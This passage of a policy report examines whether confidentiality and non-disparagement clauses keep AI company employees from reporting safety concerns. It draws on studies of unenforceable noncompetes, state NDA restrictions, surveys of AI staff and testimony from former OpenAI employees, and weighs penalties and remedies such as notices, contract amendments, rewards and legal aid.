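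The sentence about penalties addresses Connecticut's ban on terms that permit retaliation. It mentions affiliates and restrictions on sales because OpenAI's holding company controlled employees' units and their chances to sell them. A contract generally binds only those who agree to it, so each affiliate with power over the equity should sign the paragraph or put it in its own plan. The sentence about awards avoids the kind of waiver for which the SEC penalised Foot Locker.

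The contract paragraph mentions pay and working conditions because of federal labour law, and unlawful acts in the workplace because of California's Silenced No More Act. To comply with the California act, the company should also include the sentence that the state prescribes. It should add the federal notice about trade secret immunity separately, because the contract paragraph does not replace it.

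The last sentence prevents an older agreement or a broad handbook from taking these rights away, and lets the employee show the wording to a colleague or a journalist. The paragraph helps only if she notices it. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, has proposed that the law require standard wording on the front of every settlement agreement, stating which disclosures the worker can still make. An AI company could put this paragraph on the first page without waiting for such a law.

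## Do terms that cannot be enforced still keep people silent?

An unenforceable clause can still keep people silent, because most assume the contracts they sign are binding. The best evidence, from American workers outside AI, suggests that people speak more freely once the law changes, but that telling someone a clause is invalid removes only part of its effect. The evidence from AI companies is far more limited, and much of it concerns fears that no rule about contracts could remove.

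### What people believe about their contracts

The most direct studies examine noncompete clauses, in which an employee promises not to join or start a competitor after leaving. Some American states enforce these clauses, but others, including California, generally don't, so researchers can study how people behave when a clause has no legal force.

Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to believe that noncompetes, including their own, are enforceable even when they clearly are not. Employees who believed this thought their employer was more likely to sue them, and probably passed up better jobs as a result. In an experiment, the researchers told employees whether their noncompete was enforceable. According to an earlier version of the article, *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2022), this changed what employees believed and expected to do, but an unenforceable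 clause still seemed to affect whether they would take a new job.

A survey of about 11,500 people in the American labour force fits this result. Even in states that do not enforce noncompetes, employees often cited theirs as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer. The survey found no sign that they received fewer offers, so the clause seems to have influenced the employees rather than potential employers.

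*Clause and Effect* reports an experiment, which is better evidence of cause. Two competing finance firms took part, and freelance recruiters received about 14,000 offers of short-term work. The researchers randomly removed the noncompete from some of the first firm's contracts and observed who would work for the second. Removing it increased movement between the firms by 36 to 52 per cent. The clause held people back even though the researchers had arranged that nobody faced any real legal risk. The recruiters presumably didn't know this.

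Many of the recruiters seemed unaware of the noncompete until the firm wrote to them after the job ended. A forgotten clause may have little effect until a company reminds people of it.

People make the same mistake with other kinds of contract. *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, surveys experiments in which tenants and consumers felt bound by invalid terms, even if they had not read them before signing.

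These results probably carry over to NDAs, but correcting people's beliefs would be harder. Someone with a void noncompete only needs to hear that she can ignore it. An AI company's NDA is usually valid in part, so an evaluator in San Francisco would have to learn that it doesn't stop her from writing to the Attorney General but does stop her from writing to a newspaper. However, the evaluator can report to an official in confidence, while someone who joins a competitor can rarely hide it for long.

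### What happened when states narrowed NDAs

In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied NDAs directly. California and New Jersey stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain unlawful conduct at work in 2019, and Illinois did so in 2020. The researchers analysed about 3.7 million reviews posted from January 2015 to June 2021 on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate their employers.

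The three states also passed other measures on harassment at about the same time, so comparing reviews before and after the laws could have been misleading. The researchers used data from 33,000 workers to estimate the share of workers with NDAs in each of 15 industries, which ranged from 41 per cent in construction to 70 per cent in professional and technical services. They checked whether reviews changed more in industries with many NDAs than in industries with few, and whether that difference was larger in the three states than in the rest of the country.

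In an industry where 60 per cent of workers had an NDA, the average rating fell by about 0.16 stars out of five, or roughly 5 per cent. One-star reviews became 16 per cent more common. Reviewers wrote roughly 8 per cent more about the drawbacks of their workplace but no more about its advantages. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22 per cent, although that meant only about four more in every thousand reviews. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives slightly larger figures from the version published this year, with ratings down 6 per cent and mentions of harassment up 24 per cent.

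The reviewers also became about 20 per cent less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests that they had become less afraid. If workplaces had simply got worse, reviewers would probably have hidden more, because people with more to complain about normally do.

An anonymous review is very different from a report to the authorities, but Sockin and colleagues also found signs that workers complained more to the federal agencies for discrimination and workplace safety. *Building Human Capital* cites research by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that restrictions on NDAs substantially increased safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers. Such whistleblowing is the closest parallel to an AI evaluator writing to an official, though a dangerous model may not break a safety rule as workplace hazards usually do.

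News coverage accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of the changes in ratings and in how often reviewers hid details. Many workers may have heard about NDAs in the news without learning what was in their state's law. Section 2 of Connecticut's act has had little publicity, so it may change behaviour less than a reader of its text would expect.

The effect probably runs in the same direction at AI companies, but its size may differ. A Glassdoor reviewer can complain about a manager without revealing a trade secret, and thousands of colleagues could have written the same review. But only a few people may have seen a dangerous test result. The study also measures how much more people said, but not how many still kept quiet.

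A clause can keep people silent even when the company takes no action. In one case mentioned in the study, Pariss Athena described on a podcast the racism she had experienced at a technology company. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down, because she had forgotten that she was under an NDA and feared legal action. Some employers do remind people of their agreements. An employment lawyer quoted in the study says that "a strong letter", sent with a copy of the agreement, may get a former employee to remove a bad review.

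### Surveys of AI company staff

No published survey of AI staff is nearly as good as these studies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of the AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. As their reasons, 42 per cent cited fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

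The agency published the survey itself. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who didn't correct an exaggerated sales claim would count among the 82 per cent. It was also about internal meetings, where an NDA normally doesn't stop anyone from speaking. At most, the survey suggests that AI workers worry about their equity and reputation even when no contract forbids them to talk.

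AIWI's anonymous survey of insiders gives evidence of their motives but not of how common those motives are. One respondent expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". An employee would find it very hard to prove such subtle retaliation in court. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* also attributes engineers' failure to act on risks they recognise to workplace culture, and reports that the researchers plan a larger survey.

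An anonymous survey designed by AIWI and Coventry University may provide better evidence. It asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking and which channels they would use. To exclude impostors, it includes questions that only someone working at these companies should be able to answer. AIWI has promised a report, but no results were public by early December 2026. Even with a good response, the survey would probably over-represent people already interested in whistleblowing.

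### What people who signed have said

Beth Barnes signed OpenAI's release, which included a lifetime non-disparagement clause, when she left the company. In the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that she had assumed the clause did not let the company sue her for saying something true and reasonable, because that seemed absurd. She did not recall the risk of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. But she said the agreement had probably influenced her anyway, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

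Someone who stays silent to show that she can be trusted may do so even after a lawyer tells her that she doesn't have to keep her promise. A statute that voids the clause would do little to weaken that motive.

Barnes also wrote that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a few people they trusted. She thought three other pressures mattered more than the non-disparagement clause:

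1. Confidentiality agreements, because most serious criticism depends on what someone saw inside the company. The non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information.
2. Companies' informal power. A company might collaborate less with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules against her more strictly, or make life harder for her colleagues.
3. Researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

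OpenAI and Google have made concessions on non-disparagement but kept their confidentiality duties. If Barnes is right, they eased the less important restriction, though her ranking is one person's view.

Jacob Hilton, who had also signed, wrote in the same discussion that suing a former employee would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI. The contract's main effect therefore depended on how constrained people felt, which outsiders know little about. Some may have felt very constrained, and others may never have noticed the clause. Another participant replied that a lawsuit is expensive and risky enough to deter people even if they would probably win.

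According to NDTV, a DeepMind employee told The Washington Post that if the lifetime clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The employee may be wrong about Google's motive, since companies often copy old clauses without much thought. But an employee who reads the clause has no way to know whether the company intends to enforce it.

Two examples show why informal power is hard to regulate. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for the firing, her former colleagues can see that she objected and then lost her job. LawAI notes that California's AI law, unlike the EU directive, does not protect a whistleblower's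 family. In the San Francisco Bay Area, both spouses often work in AI, so someone who reports her employer may worry about her husband's job as well as her own.

People may also share a view privately for a long time before anyone states it in public. In September 2026 researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Contracts may have had little to do with their earlier public silence, because people also keep quiet out of loyalty, ambition or doubt.

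Insider testimony is unlikely to include the people silenced most effectively, such as those who still believe they may not even mention their agreements. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* collects accounts from 6 named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous insiders, all of whom chose to talk. The nonprofit Palisade Research has filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of leading AI companies and released 12 of them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on the series, reports that the organisers recruited through their own contacts, that most people who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that safety staff are over-represented.

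It is also hard to assess people's claims that a clause never affected them. As one participant in the OpenAI discussion argued, outsiders would be unwise to rely on such a claim from someone who works on AI policy, even if it is sincere.

### What a forbidden clause costs a company

If the only penalty for an unenforceable clause is that a court will ignore it, a company loses nothing by including it. *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* points out that most contracts never reach a court. Until a contract does, the company benefits when people obey the clause.

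Connecticut and California add only small penalties. The table shows them for a developer that has annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, and puts a forbidden clause in 500 contracts. It also shows what the developer would pay at the rate J.P. Morgan paid the SEC, about $50,000 for each client who signed its release.

| Penalty | One violation in total | One violation per contract | Share of annual revenue, counted per contract |
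|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, up to $1,000 | $1,000 | $500,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| California, up to $10,000 | $10,000 | $5 million | 1 per cent |
| J.P. Morgan's rate, about $50,000 | Not applicable | $25 million | 5 per cent |

For a company with revenue of $50 billion, these shares would be a hundred times smaller.

Neither Connecticut's nor California's AI law specifies how to count violations. Connecticut could argue that a developer commits a separate violation with each employee contract that contains forbidden terms, and the developer could answer that its single policy is one violation. California's penalty is harder to predict. If a court linked it to retaliation, the court might count only the employees the company had punished, perhaps just one.

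The employee usually has far more at stake than the company. Connecticut could penalize a company at most $1,000 for each contract in violation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's release. Meta is seeking $50,000 from Sarah Wynn-Williams for each breach of her severance agreement.

The penalty deters even less because the state may never see the contract. If a company thinks there is a one in ten chance that Connecticut's Attorney General will discover its 500 contracts and win the maximum penalty, its expected penalty is $50,000, or $100 per contract. It might willingly pay that to avoid a single embarrassing disclosure.

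Injunctions and legal fees can matter more than fines. If a judge orders a company to drop a clause, it cannot simply pay a fine and keep using it. If a Californian employee wins a retaliation case after her lawyers have worked 1,500 hours at $600 an hour, the company may owe $900,000 in legal fees, which is 90 times the state's maximum penalty for one violation. LawAI thinks that a whistleblower's lawsuit could deter a large developer even though the state's fine will not. But an employee can bring that case only if she has spoken up and the company has punished her, so a clause that scares everyone into silence also prevents these lawsuits.

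So far, publicity has produced the fastest changes. OpenAI promised not to enforce its terms six days after the first article about them, and Google made its promise nine days after Sofia Liguori's BBC interview. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin suggests that publicity works partly because companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and recruit people. But publicity requires someone to speak first, and at Google it produced a promise rather than amended contracts.

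### Which remedies would help

Notices to staff are cheap and probably useful. Prescott and Starr's experiment suggests that correct information changes what people intend to do, though it does not completely remove the terms' effect. A notice would be most useful if it explained which parts of the employee's own contract do not apply to which reports. Training could help employees remember this, but the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave a zero for comprehensive whistleblowing training to all eight AI companies it graded.

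Hostead, Huang and Pinto (2025) explain in *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* why new laws on NDAs might change little without such efforts. Workers may not know about the law, and those who do may still expect to need a lawyer or to suffer informal retaliation. A notice can solve the first problem much more easily than the second.

A duty to amend old contracts would do more than a notice, because employees would not have to weigh the notice against a clause still in their contracts. The best evidence for this is *Clause and Effect*, in which removing the noncompete changed people's behavior as well as their stated intentions. Amending 500 contracts is also cheaper than leaving each employee to find out what hers means. If one legal review costs the company $20,000, it pays $40 per contract. If each employee paid a lawyer $2,000 instead, they would spend $1 million in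 total.

*Deterring Unenforceable Terms* uses similar reasoning to argue for a general penalty on companies that put clearly unenforceable terms in mass contracts. The requirement that terms be clearly unenforceable would limit the penalty's effect on AI companies. A lifetime ban on all disclosures might meet it in California, but in Connecticut even lawyers can't be sure whether the law forbids a bare duty of silence.

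Individual release letters free their recipients from the duty to stay silent, but the recipients may still not speak. Kelsey Piper wrote in the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that most of the former employees who received OpenAI's release email did not comment publicly right away. Hilton suggested that some still had legal doubts or saw other ways the company could retaliate, some wanted to avoid controversy, and many did not want to criticise their former employer anyway. Piper also found that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive the email but could get a release by asking human resources. Anyone who asks reveals to the company that they may want to speak, so companies should send the letters without waiting for requests.

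Releasing people from secrecy terms can help even those who never make a public accusation. The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026) describes a study of California's STAND Act, which limits secret settlements of sexual harassment and assault claims. Survivors linked forced silence to isolation, trouble finding work and fear of enforcement. The researchers found that the act had improved survivors' lives. A former AI employee who can tell a new employer why she left may benefit similarly, though her experience will usually have been far less painful.

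Rewards could offset some of what a whistleblower stands to lose. AIWI cites a 2021 SEC report in which three quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem internally, though companies sometimes fear that rewards encourage employees to bypass internal channels. The three-quarters figure excludes people whose tips earned no award. Rewards also depend on fines. If Connecticut collected the full $500,000 for 500 contracts and paid the informant 30 per cent, the SEC's top rate, she would receive $150,000, less than a tenth of what Kokotajlo risked. If she had reported a danger that broke no law, there might be no fine to share.

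Legal aid would help most where a clause is only partly valid, because even a careful employee can't work out her legal position from a notice. Giving her a few hours of free advice before she reports would cost little, but defending her against a determined company could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, as it did for Tyler Shultz's parents. The argument for legal aid is mostly an inference from what workers say they fear, and no one has tested it with experiments like those on noncompetes.

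### Would companies leak more or share less?

The main argument against voiding terms broadly is that staff would leak more secrets, or that companies would share less with them. *Clause and Effect* found no increase in leaks when firms removed noncompetes, with estimates precise enough to rule out even small effects. But every contract in the experiment kept its nondisclosure agreement. The result therefore supports dropping extra restrictions such as non-disparagement clauses, but does not show that a company could safely drop confidentiality altogether.

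The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession reports that California's STAND Act did not cause the dramatic harms critics predicted, which is also reassuring. But the act deals with harassment settlements, which rarely contain anything as valuable to a competitor as a training method.

There is better evidence that companies change whom they hire. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, found that after states weakened NDAs, startups hired fewer women, apparently because they saw greater legal risk. But the same startups promoted more women and lost more male managers. An AI company might similarly avoid applicants who have campaigned on safety, and a rejected applicant could rarely prove why.

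A company could also restrict dangerous test results to ten people instead of a hundred, so that fewer employees could report them. But engineers can't fix a flaw they don't know about. California's law also gives companies a reason to share more. As LawAI points out, an employee may tell the Attorney General if she reasonably believes her company has failed to report a serious incident on time, so the company can prevent mistaken complaints by telling staff when it has reported one. Fear of leaks to competitors is a stronger reason to restrict access, but a law that protects only reports to officials and superiors still lets the company sue over those leaks.
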